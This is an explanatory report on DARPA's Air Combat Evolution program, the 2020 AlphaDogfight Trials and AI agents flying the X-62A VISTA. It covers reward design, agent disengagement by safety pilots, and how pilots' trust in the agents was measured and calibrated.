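# Human direction of AI agents in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program and the X-62A VISTA flights

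## What was the ACE program trying to find out?

In May 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for advanced technology, announced a research program called Air Combat Evolution (ACE). The program dealt with air combat within visual range, commonly called dogfighting. DARPA wanted to know whether software could fly a dogfight, whether pilots would come to trust it to do so, and how to measure that trust. Its contractors trained AI agents, programs that read the state of an aircraft and its opponent and issue flight commands, to fight in simulation. From December 2022, those agents flew a modified F-16 fighter called the X-62A VISTA, with a safety pilot aboard who could take back control at any time.

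### The division of labour

In DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the program's first manager, Air Force Lt. Col. Dan Javorsek, described a future in which AI does the split-second manoeuvring of a dogfight while the pilot directs large numbers of uncrewed aircraft. The idea was part of "mosaic warfare", a wider DARPA concept for replacing some expensive crewed aircraft with many cheap uncrewed ones that commanders could recombine or lose without disaster. A pilot who has to fly every turn by hand has little attention left to command such a force.

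DARPA's program page, *ACE*, describes the division of work in more detail. The human develops the overall strategy for an engagement, selects and ranks targets, and chooses the best weapon. The agent handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. DARPA writes that a human "may" perform the higher functions, so the page describes an intended arrangement and does not require a person to choose the target.

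All of this depends on trust, because a pilot who keeps checking the agent's flying gains very little from handing it over. Javorsek therefore would make the scenarios harder only once pilots believed that the algorithms could handle "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". Trust also mattered for policy. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* reported that military leaders liked to stress their preference for a human "on the loop" in lethal decisions, meaning that a system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. This arrangement can fail if the supervisor trusts the system too little and interferes constantly, or trusts it too much and stops watching.

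### Why dogfighting

DARPA chose dogfights because they have a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and because the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. It did not expect many dogfights in future wars. The choice also had a precedent in how air forces train new pilots, who learn to dogfight soon after they learn to take off, navigate and land. DARPA described this training as a test in which pilots build both skill and trust.

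FedScoop's *The AI warfighter is coming, and it starts with dogfighting* quoted Javorsek calling a dogfight "a pretty simple problem to solve" and complaining that the media had portrayed it as the height of human creativity. In 2020, Warwick's *DARPA’s ACE Wants To Automate Dogfighting To Empower AI* reported that DARPA also argued that the range of possible solutions is bounded, so the harder part is getting the pilot to trust the AI. DARPA's solicitation notice of June 2019, reproduced in HigherGov's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019), placed the dogfight between the physics-based automation that operators already trust and the more complex teamwork that DARPA wanted later.

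Dogfighting was a good first test because it is simple, but that simplicity also limits what anyone can conclude from it. An agent that wins a contest with a clear score has not shown that it can cope when the score is unclear, for instance when nobody is sure which aircraft are hostile. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) quotes Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying that every lesson from the flights "applies to every task you could give to an autonomous system". That may be true of lessons about how to test such software safely, but evidence from other tasks is needed to extend the claim to lessons about how far to trust it.

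### The four technical areas

DARPA split the program into four technical areas. The contractors below are those that DARPA (2020) named once all four were under contract.

1. Agent performance: Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and physicsAI were to develop agents for one-on-one fights and then for two-on-one and two-on-two.
2. Trust: SoarTech was to model and measure pilots' trust in the agents and design new cockpit interfaces.
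3. Scaling: Dynetics and Lockheed Martin were to evaluate how well the agents' algorithms carried over to larger battles with many aircraft.
4. Full-scale aircraft: Calspan was to supply L-39 jets on which the agents and the new interfaces could fly with a safety pilot aboard.

### How an agent learns to dogfight

The agents learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rewards used to train one such agent. Lockheed Martin entered it in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest that DARPA sponsored in 2019 and 2020, before ACE's flight tests.

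In the contest, an aircraft scored damage whenever its opponent was inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. The damage per second fell linearly with distance, from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An untrained agent may never get its opponent into that cone, and then it has nothing to learn from. So the Lockheed Martin team, with advice from fighter pilots, added smaller, more frequent rewards and penalties.

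One part of that agent, which its designers called the "conservative shooter", earns about 3 points for each step it keeps its nose pointed within one degree of an opponent 1,900 feet away. It loses about 4 points for each step it flies at 1,000 feet above the ground, the contest's minimum altitude. If it follows its opponent down to that height with perfect aim, it nets about −1 point per step, so training pushes it to give up the shot. At 1,400 feet the altitude penalty is almost zero, and the same shot brings a clear net gain.

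A penalty of this kind discourages the agent from flying low but does not prevent it. If the designers had set the reward for a shot at 10 points, the same training would have favoured the dive. A guaranteed minimum altitude has to be enforced from outside the agent.

The agent also sent commands to the simulated ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. No person can approve commands at that rate, so people have to direct the agent through what they set up beforehand and what they can interrupt.

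Agents trained in simulation might also fail in real aircraft. In The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*, Javorsek warned that earlier AI projects had often failed when moved to the real world, because some solutions relied too heavily on quirks of the simulation. That is a reason to test agents in real flights before asking pilots to trust them.

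### The aircraft and the organizations

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16D, heavily modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to Edwards Air Force Base in California, where it flies, it carries a pilot and a safety pilot. The Air Force Test Pilot School operates it with support from Calspan and Lockheed Martin. The aircraft first flew in 1992, and Gray estimated that almost a thousand students and staff had used it to practise testing aircraft with "dangerously poor flying qualities". The school therefore had decades of experience with control software that might handle an aircraft badly. For autonomy work, engineers added onboard systems that host an agent and pass its commands to the flight controls.

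Before turning to the X-62A, DARPA had planned to move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-size jets. In February 2022 it was still advertising for the full-scale work, in the notice *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4* (2022). In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, by then the program manager, explained that the X-62A had let the team skip the small aircraft and save a year or more. The agents therefore went straight from simulation to an aircraft with people in it, so a dependable way to stop them mattered from the first flight.

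DARPA set the aims and hired the contractors, and the Test Pilot School provided the aircraft and test pilots. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory each flew their own agents on the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA also had the Johns Hopkins laboratory build and manage the simulation for the AlphaDogfight Trials (DARPA, 2019). For the trust research, the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory flew test pilots in L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physiological responses.

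The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) was also a partner, and it had a separate program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, whose agents practised combat beyond visual range. AFRL's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023) gives a total of 12 test flights for December 2022 across both that program and ACE.

The approach has since spread beyond this aircraft. DARPA (2026) reported that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a switch for changing between human and AI control.

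### Four questions about directing an agent

*Directability* is how far a person can set, limit, change or stop what an automated system does while it is working. *How to make automated systems team players* describes it as one of two characteristics that designers must build into automation from the start. The other is observability, which lets people see what the system is doing and will do next. For an agent flying a fighter, directability can be broken into four questions.

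1. Who starts the agent? Somebody decides when it takes over the controls, and in what situation.
2. What limits it? The limits may be habits that the agent learned from penalties, or boundaries that separate equipment enforces.
3. Who can change its aim while it acts? A pilot might want it to leave one opponent for another, or to defend when it has been attacking.
4. Who can stop it? Somebody must be able to take the aircraft back, quickly and whatever the agent is doing.

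Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. Giving a safety pilot a reliable off switch settles the fourth question but not the third. If the pilot can correct the agent only by switching it off, a pilot who disagrees with its choice of target has to fly the fight by hand, which is the workload ACE was supposed to remove. The third question matters most for DARPA's division of labour, in which the human chooses strategy and targets.

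### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Officials connected with ACE often used "trust" to mean several things that researchers distinguish. Trust itself is an attitude, which *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, defines as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as a driver leaving the automation on and watching the road less. Trustworthiness is a quality of the system, and *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* divides it into five properties, including how rarely the automation makes errors, how well it handles variations of its task, and whether it communicates what it will do next.

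Reliance usually follows trust, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. For example, a test pilot may keep both hands off the stick because the test plan requires it, even while expecting the agent to make a bad decision. Conversely, a safety rule may require a pilot to take over from an agent they fully trust.

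This affects how to read any measurement. Warwick described one that DARPA had in mind, the "crosscheck ratio", which is roughly how often the pilot grabs the stick to counteract the automation. It records reliance, so a low figure could mean that the pilot trusted the agent, but also that the pilot had been told not to interfere or that the flight was uneventful. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, therefore sort the available measures into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals, and distinguish attitudes of trust from trusting behaviour.

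ACE's aims for pilots' trust were somewhat in tension. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge of the program, said in 2020 that it was ultimately about "teaching humans to trust autonomy". SoarTech, the contractor for the trust work, described its task as measuring a pilot's trust, comparing it with what the agent could actually do, and adjusting the trust to fit. This is trust calibration, which aims to match a person's reliance on a system to the system's reliability. The two aims agree when pilots trust an agent less than its reliability justifies, but when they trust it more, calibration means making them warier. DARPA's program page lists both aims, to "calibrate" and to "increase" trust. Neither that page nor the 2019 announcement gives a figure for how much trust would be enough, or how well an agent must perform to justify it.

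Lee and See explain in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that people rely on trust when the automation is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for them to understand it completely. A pilot whose aircraft is flown by a neural network issuing dozens of commands a second is in that position for the whole flight.

### Timeline, 2019 to May 2024

- May 2019: DARPA announces ACE.
- October 2019: DARPA selects eight teams for the AlphaDogfight Trials.
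- August 2020: The winning agent beats an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator.
- November 2020: DARPA names five developers of agents for ACE.
- 2021: Agents fly simulated team dogfights with missiles as well as guns, as The War Zone reported.
- June 2021: The Air Force renames the NF-16D VISTA the X-62A.
- December 2022: ACE agents fly the X-62A for the first time.
- January 2023: The Test Pilot School hosts an ACE trust event in simulators.
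- September 2023: An agent in the X-62A flies the first dogfights against a human-piloted F-16; the results remain classified.
- April 2024: The agency makes the dogfights public in DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).
- May 2024: Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rides in the X-62A under AI control, as Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported.

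## What did the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials show?

The AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, were DARPA's first attempt to find out whether an algorithm could learn air combat within visual range. DARPA described the trials as related to ACE but not formally part of it, and hoped they would attract developers to the larger program. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the laboratory's account, lists this aim and two others, which were to see whether firms outside the usual defence contractors would take part and whether a competition would speed up the work. None of these aims concerned how a person would direct an agent once it was fighting.

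### Teams, events and rules

DARPA picked Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest team had four people, and there was no prize money.

The first event was on 19–21 November 2019 and the second on 28–30 January 2020, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020). (DARPA's later statement on the results puts the first event in October, but DeMay and colleagues also give November.) The teams flew a simulated F-15 at the first event and a simulated F-16 from the second onwards. The pandemic delayed the final, so the organisers added an online practice tournament in May. They broadcast the final from the laboratory on 18–20 August 2020.

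On the first day of the final, each agent fought five programs that the laboratory had written (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event*, 2020). The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile. The most advanced, "AlphaMav0", had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. On the second day the agents fought each other. On the third, the best four played a knockout tournament, and the winner fought a human pilot.

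An aircraft lost a fight when its "health" reached zero or when it flew below 1,000 feet, a limit pilots call the hard deck. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. The aircraft fired no bullets but did damage automatically whenever the opponent was inside the narrow cone ahead of the nose. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, explained that this spared the teams from training an agent when to pull the trigger, for which there is very little data. The agents therefore decided only where to point the aircraft and never decided to fire a weapon.

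### How Lockheed Martin's agent worked

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, finished second. It used hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a task between programs at different levels. Pope and colleagues trained three specialists that could each fly a whole fight, then trained a selector to choose which one controlled the aircraft. The selector chose ten times a second, once for every five commands a specialist issued.

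The specialists received data on their own aircraft's height, attitude, speed, accelerations, fuel and control positions, and on the opponent's height, attitude and speed. The selector received fewer inputs. Each specialist was a neural network with one very wide layer of 12,288 units. The training method, soft actor-critic, adds a bonus to the usual rewards when a program varies its actions, so that it keeps exploring.

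The specialists differed mainly in their rewards. The first tried to reach the "control zone", an area behind the opponent's tail from which the opponent cannot shake off its pursuer. Part of its reward came from this formula:

r = (θ − 2) · S(φ) − θ + 1

Here θ is 0 when the agent's nose points at the opponent and 1 when it points directly away, while φ is 0 when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 1 when it is directly in front of the opponent's nose. S(φ) rises steeply from almost 0 to almost 1 as φ passes one half. An agent that is behind its opponent and pointing at it therefore gets about 1 point. If the two aircraft are nose to nose, θ is still 0 but S(φ) is close to 1, and the agent loses about 1 point. This part of the reward taught the specialist to prefer a position behind the opponent to a head-on pass.

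The other two specialists, the conservative shooter from the earlier altitude example and an "aggressive shooter", had a different term in its place, −θ^(4/9). That term penalizes the agent for pointing away from the opponent, regardless of which side it attacks from, so both shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. They differed in their reward for an accurate shot at each distance and in their penalty when the opponent had an accurate shot at them. The table compares approximate values per step, calculated from the formulas that Pope and colleagues published, with the damage that the contest awarded.

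| Distance | Contest damage per second | Aggressive shooter: shot made / shot received | Conservative shooter: shot made / shot received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 feet | 0.88 | +0.04 / −3.8 | +0.05 / −3.0 |
| 1,200 feet | 0.72 | +3.7 / −3.6 | +2.9 / −3.0 |
| 2,700 feet | 0.12 | +2.2 / −2.8 | +2.9 / −3.0 |

At 1,200 feet, the reward and penalty in a nose-to-nose exchange roughly cancel out for either shooter. At 800 feet, the exchange is a heavy loss because the reward for shooting is almost zero but the penalty for receiving fire is still large. The contest, by contrast, scored the closer shot higher.

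Training a specialist took up to a month. The team then froze all three specialists and trained the selector for up to a week. PHANG-MAN practised against itself and thirty other opponents, and the training system gave it more fights against those that were hard for it to beat. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the specialists, and the team adjusted the rewards until the flying looked right.

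The selector needed its own penalty for flying low, even though each specialist had already learned to avoid the hard deck. Without that penalty, the selector might have learned to switch between specialists in a sequence that flew the aircraft into the ground.

The combination worked better than its parts. In sets of 100 practice fights, the version that entered the final won 62 to 26 against the conservative shooter alone and 65 to 16 against the aggressive shooter alone, with the rest drawn.

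The team also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different types of graphics processor. These differences built up as the agent issued 50 commands a second, and sometimes turned a win into a loss. An agent tested on one computer could therefore perform differently when flown on another. The team dealt with this by training the agent on rounded numbers.

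### Heron's agent and the final

Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, called its agent Falco. Much of what is public about Falco comes from remarks by its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, around the time of the final. Bell told Aviation Week that Falco trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, which had different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. The company counted at least 4 billion training examples. Falco learned directly which actions led to rewards, without trying to predict what its opponent would do next.

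Bell said that Falco also issued commands less often than its rivals, about ten times a second, while most competitors seemed to use 50. In Aviation Today (2020), he said that the lower rate made the agent fly more smoothly and forced it to commit to a path. Before lining up a shot, he explained, it had to determine that its path over the next three seconds would keep the opponent in the cone.

According to the Center for Public Integrity, Falco's tactic was to turn towards its enemy at once, fly straight at it while scoring hits, and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Falco recorded 213 kills against other programs and lost 16 times. On the last day it beat Aurora's agent 17–2 and then PHANG-MAN 16–4.

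Bell thought Falco beat PHANG-MAN because its aim was steadier, so it kept doing damage in the fractions of a second when its opponent's aim slipped. But Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots than Falco, which fits this explanation badly. PHANG-MAN's shots came from further away, though, so each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, it tended to break off and look for a better position, while Falco kept coming. Falco only just survived many of the fights.

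The Lockheed Martin team suspected it had caused this itself. To give the shooters more practice at close combat, it had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten during their training, which rewarded patience. It had also never given PHANG-MAN the opponent's health as an input, so the agent could not detect when it was about to win. The reward values in the table suggest another cause, since they discouraged close exchanges of fire. DeMay and colleagues warn that hand-made rewards of this kind often encourage behaviour the designer did not intend. They trained their own agents mainly on a sequence of gradually harder tasks.

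### Five rounds against a pilot

The human pilot appeared only under the call sign "Banger". *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020) identified him as a member of the District of Columbia Air National Guard and a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset.

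Falco won all five rounds, and Banger never got a shot at it. Each round started from a neutral position, and in the first four Falco quickly shot him down at the merge, the point where two fighters first pass each other. Between rounds, Banger said on the broadcast that "standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working" (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*).

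The rules barred agents from learning during the event, but Banger could learn, and he had watched Falco's earlier fights. DIGIT reported that he survived longer with each round, but DeMay and colleagues, who ran the event, write that he got through the early passes only in the fifth round, by manoeuvring hard out of Falco's plane of turn. According to Aviation Week, he also took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was sensible, because at earlier trials Heron's agents had flown into the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations. But Heron had trained out that fault in the months before the final, and Falco stayed above the hard deck and won.

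The result is unlikely to be luck, since a pilot with even odds in each round would lose all five about 3% of the time. Pope and colleagues also report that PHANG-MAN beat a graduate of the same instructor course 5–0, again with many shots from head-on and from the side, so the advantage did not depend on anything unique to Falco. But these were short matches in a single simulator, and Banger had about ten minutes of fighting to find a counter to a tactic that his training had taught him not to use.

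### How the contest differed from flight

The simulator gave the agents the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft at every moment, with no sensor error. A real fighter has to estimate its opponent's position from radar, cameras or the pilot's eyes, any of which can lose track of it. Falco's main strength, holding a target inside a cone two degrees wide, is the skill most likely to suffer when the target's position is uncertain. To reduce Banger's disadvantage, the organisers had his headset show an arrow towards the opponent when it was out of view and a red flash when he was taking hits, but he still had to turn that information into hand movements.

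The contest also left out the safety rules that pilots follow in practice combat. These rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to make gun attacks from angles greater than 135 degrees, which are nearly head-on. Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely violated these limits. The 500-foot rule mainly prevents collisions, but it also matters in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

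Banger agreed that the rules would not apply in real combat, but said that years of obeying them build habits. He was reluctant to risk a collision, and Falco could exploit that. The 5–0 score therefore partly reflects a difference in the risks each side took. A fairer test of flying skill would have held both to the same rules. The developers had to add such rules before their agents could fly with people aboard.

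Falco also lost nothing by risking a collision. Pope and colleagues wrote that aggressive nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible where self-preservation is paramount, and suggested that their own more cautious agent would make the better wingman. Their agent had come second, so they had an interest in saying this, but the point still holds because the contest gave teams no reason to preserve their aircraft beyond the end of a round.

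The simulation also left out the physical strain of flight, which helped Banger. The simulated aircraft pulled turns of up to 9 g, at which a pilot weighs nine times as much as normal and has to fight to stay conscious, but Banger sat in a chair at 1 g. Verdict reported that the agent was limited to turns that a real F-16 could withstand.

All the fights were one against one, with guns only, and nobody had to decide whether to fight. When agents later fought a pilot in real aircraft, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall judged it "roughly an even fight", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

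### What people could and could not direct

Nobody directed an agent during a fight. The organisers set the starting positions and began the round, and then the agents flew until one side lost or time ran out. PHANG-MAN could not have taken an order, because its published list of inputs covers the state of the two aircraft and includes no instructions from a person. Its selector, a neural network, changed tactics during the fight by choosing between the three specialists several times a second.

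People greatly influenced the agents before the contests. Pilots advised on PHANG-MAN's rewards. Janes reported that Heron's engineers replayed and analysed their agent's flying after its missions, and retrained it over several months until it stopped hitting the hard deck. The teams could make large changes this way, but only slowly and between events.

The contest did not test any way for a person to step in during a fight, and PHANG-MAN's loss in the final shows the drawback. Its designers could watch it break off at 800 feet from a nearly defeated opponent, but they could not tell it to press on. They could only have changed the rewards and trained it again, which would have taken days at least. Because the fight was simulated, the only consequence was that PHANG-MAN finished second.

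### Did the agents earn pilots' respect?

Before the final, DARPA's Javorsek said that the contest was "all about increasing trust in AI", whoever won. He said that an agent that earned an F-16 pilot's respect would bring effective human-machine teamwork one step closer. Afterwards, in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), he called the trials "a phenomenal success" that had done exactly what DARPA set out to do.

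In the same statement, he noted that the agent won "in this limited environment". He was blunter with Pressman, saying that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust anything that exists only in simulation. Coffee or Die quoted Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, as calling Falco's aim "superhuman" but the whole exercise "a far cry" from real F-16 training. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reported that DARPA officials thought AI had a long way to go before pilots would hand it the controls in combat. David Honey, then DARPA's acting deputy director, was less cautious. In his opening speech, before the final had produced any results, he declared the program's tools ready for weapons designers to use.

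DARPA's statement on the results did not report measuring pilots' trust before or after the event; the program's trust experiments came later. The evidence that pilots respected the AI comes from individual pilots' comments. Banger told Aviation Week that he would lack integrity if he denied trusting the AI's fine control of the aircraft and its ability to get kills. He added that in a real war he would love an autonomous aircraft to take the head-on shot for him. A Navy squadron commander, writing in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, was impressed by the trials but not worried about his job.

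Javorsek had said he would consider the contest a success if it convinced "even a couple of pilots" that the agent was making smart decisions. By that modest standard, it probably succeeded. Banger praised the agent's aim and handling, but he had not seen how it would behave with bad information or around aircraft it must not hit. A pilot would need to know both before deciding whether to stop watching it.

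DARPA soon drew a broader lesson, that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021), a talk to a defence industry conference, listed this as "not debatable" and where the human sits on the loop as "debatable". The claim about pilots may turn out to be right, but the trials are weak evidence for it because they set a pilot against programs working alone, and no pilot had help from an AI.

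## How did pilots switch an agent on and off in the X-62A?

The AlphaDogfight Trials needed no off switch, because an agent that crashed lost only a round of a simulated contest. The Air Force has only one X-62A, and it carries two people. Its safety pilot could disengage an agent by hand at any time, and the aircraft could also disengage one automatically. Both methods date from the 1990s.

### A second flight control system

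An F-16 pilot controls the aircraft through a flight control computer, which moves the control surfaces. The designers made the aircraft slightly unstable so that it would turn more sharply, and the computer has to correct its flight constantly. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, repeats a saying that the pilot only sends this computer a "request". Returning control of an F-16 to its pilot therefore also returns it to the computer.

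The X-62A has a second flight control system, the VSS. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) describes the original version, which ran in parallel with the normal F-16 system. Once the crew engaged it in flight, it had almost full authority over the horizontal tail, ailerons, rudder, trailing-edge flaps and engine thrust. The pilot in the front seat flew through the VSS, which made the aircraft feel like the one being simulated. A safety pilot in the back seat could take over at any time.

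A rebuilt VSS first flew on 20 September 2022. Calspan (2022), which supplies it, said that it still operates alongside the original flight control computer. An ACE agent in effect took the front-seat pilot's place and flew through the VSS, while the ordinary F-16 controls remained available to the safety pilot.

This design also explains why the team could fly new agents so soon after changing them. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005) says that engineers can change the simulation system's software without extensive checks because the aircraft's safety does not depend on that system. Kohler, however, described the software that the ACE team changed as "flight-critical". Both descriptions can be true because an agent's software controls the aircraft while it is engaged, but the aircraft should survive if that software fails. It should survive only if the crew or the aircraft can always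 disengage the agent.

### The path of a command

Several organisations built the systems between an agent and the control surfaces, and each has mainly described its own part. Together, their accounts suggest that a command passed from the agent through ADOM, then SACS, then the VSS. The order of ADOM and SACS is an inference, because APL says only that ADOM connected the agents to the aircraft.

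According to Search, ACE's agents controlled the equivalent of a pilot's stick, rudder pedals and throttle. The system gave them their opponent's position and movements directly, so they did not have to find it with radar or cameras. In the air, they therefore kept one of the advantages they had in the simulated contest. Search estimates that describing the opponent's position and movements took fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors might produce megabits of data every second.

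The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) wrote ADOM, the software that connected the agents to the aircraft. ADOM let agents from different developers fly in the same test set-up. APL says it also developed simulated weapons, put the training rules and safety protocols into the software, and set up the communication links between the components. Mike Avera, APL's technical lead for ACE, said that without ADOM "the AI agents can't fly the X-62A". APL does not say whether ADOM could block a command that would break a rule, or only report the violation.

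SACS, an onboard computing system made by Lockheed Martin, hosted the agents and translated between autonomy software and the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from September 2024 flights that tested a safety filter on the X-62A. The software in those tests commanded a g-force and a roll rate. SACS converted the g-force into a pitch rate, and lower layers of the control system calculated how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. ACE's agents issued different commands, but SACS had the same general job.

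A translator of this kind can introduce errors. In an example from a 2022 safety study of a similar system, discussed below, software sends a speed in feet per second to a system that expects knots. A request for 500 feet per second (about 296 knots) would then become a request for 500 knots. The published descriptions of SACS cover hosting and translation but do not describe it rejecting dangerous commands.

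If the aircraft breaches one of the preset constraints, the VSS disengages completely, and the agent and the simulation lose control together. The normal F-16 system then responds only to the safety pilot. The VSS cannot block a single bad command and leave the agent in control.

### What model following does

The new VSS worked with a "model-following algorithm", which Airforce Technology attributes to Lockheed Martin. Model following makes one aircraft behave like another. The computer holds a mathematical model of that other aircraft. When the pilot or agent moves the stick, the computer calculates how the imitated aircraft would respond. It then moves the real control surfaces to produce the same response, and corrects them if the real aircraft falls behind the model or overshoots it.

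For example, if an agent commands a sharp roll and the model predicts 100 degrees per second but the X-62A reaches only 90, the algorithm increases the aileron movement until the aircraft's roll rate matches the prediction. The agent needs no information about how the X-62A handles. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the aircraft, said in a DARPA video that agents sent their commands as if to a simulated model of VISTA, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

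Before the ACE flights, the test team used the system to imitate a Learjet 25 business jet, an MQ-20 drone and an F-16. Chris Cotting, then the Test Pilot School's director of research, explained in Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* that the X-62A, itself an F-16, simulated an F-16 because individual F-16s perform slightly differently and the simulated version removes that variation.

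For an agent trained in simulation, this should also make the real aircraft behave more like the simulated one. It cannot remove every difference, because the airframe still has physical limits. Calspan's 2005 fact sheet lists five kinds of motion that the aircraft can reproduce, and sideways force is not among them. After the first flights, Hefron, the ACE program manager, told Breaking Defense that the team had found "some differences" from the simulations but no major problems.

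### Starting an agent

Cotting described the procedure to Breaking Defense shortly before the first ACE flights in December 2022. It had five steps.

1. The pilot flies the X-62A to the planned height and speed.
2. The person in the front seat loads the simulation of the chosen aircraft, and the pilot engages it.
3. The person in front uses a tablet to load an agent into SACS.
4. The crew selects one of several test patterns that the team set up in advance.
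5. Somebody presses a button in the cockpit, and the agent starts flying.

The crew put the aircraft into known starting conditions before the agent took over, so the agent never took over from a pilot in the middle of an unplanned situation. In the flights that Cotting described, the agents' opponents and wingmen were computer-controlled virtual aircraft, so the team could set their starting conditions too.

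Breaking Defense does not report who pressed the button. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a safety study, describes a more detailed division of work for a proposed flight test called "Have Leash". In that plan, staff in a ground control room choose the test points, and a test pilot or engineer aboard selects each one and activates the neural network. The safety pilot flies the aircraft to the test range and between test points, and watches while the network is flying. ACE may have divided the work the same way, but Have Leash was only a plan for a different experiment.

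#### Who sat where

The safety pilot sat in the rear cockpit, where Calspan had moved all the controls that the pilot in command needs, so the person in front did not have to be qualified on the aircraft. Anyone who could pass a flight physical could sit in front, though it was usually a flight engineer or somebody overseeing the agent. Breaking Defense described the safety pilot as a highly skilled F-16 instructor with special training on VISTA, and reported that only three people were qualified at the time.

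Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's flight in May 2024 used this arrangement. Kendall sat in front, the safety pilot sat behind him, and neither touched the controls during the agent tests, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

Hobbs and colleagues put the safety pilot in the front seat and the engineer in the back, without giving a reason. This conflicts with every other description of the X-62A's crew. It may be a mistake, or a change the team would have made for a test in close formation. There is much better evidence that the safety pilot sat in the back seat during the ACE flights.

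The crew's duties changed more than their seating arrangement. In an earlier description of VISTA, FlightGlobal reported that the rear pilot managed the simulation settings and kept command of the aircraft. By 2022, the person in front loaded the simulations and agents, which left the safety pilot with less to do besides flying and monitoring.

#### Changing agents

Crews could use the tablet to change agents without landing. They loaded the agent after take-off, once the simulation was engaged, so they could stop one agent, return to the starting conditions and load another if SACS already held it. Breaking Defense does not describe a specific flight on which a crew changed agents this way. On 9 December 2022, the X-62A flew two different AI systems on separate flights less than two hours apart.

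The team changed an agent's software on the ground. Cotting said that he could "just go out to the aircraft and change it", then use the parked aircraft as its own simulator to check the result. Hatch (2023), in *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA*, reports that the team sometimes flew an updated agent in as little as 14 hours. This is remarkably quick for aircraft software, but too slow for a pilot who wants the agent to behave differently within seconds.

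### Could a pilot change an agent's aim during a manoeuvre?

The crew chose the agent and the test pattern before pressing the button to engage the agent. After that, public accounts of the ACE flights mention only letting the agent continue or disengaging it. None describes a pilot redirecting an agent in flight. The software may still have allowed this, as DARPA has not released a full description of the cockpit controls. But DARPA would have had good reason to publicise such an ability, because it would have been a notable achievement for a program about teamwork between pilots and AI.

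Search's account of the training supports the same conclusion. In preparation for flight, each team received a fixed task and fixed inputs and outputs for its agent. Like PHANG-MAN, an agent trained this way could take an order only if its developers had given it an input for one.

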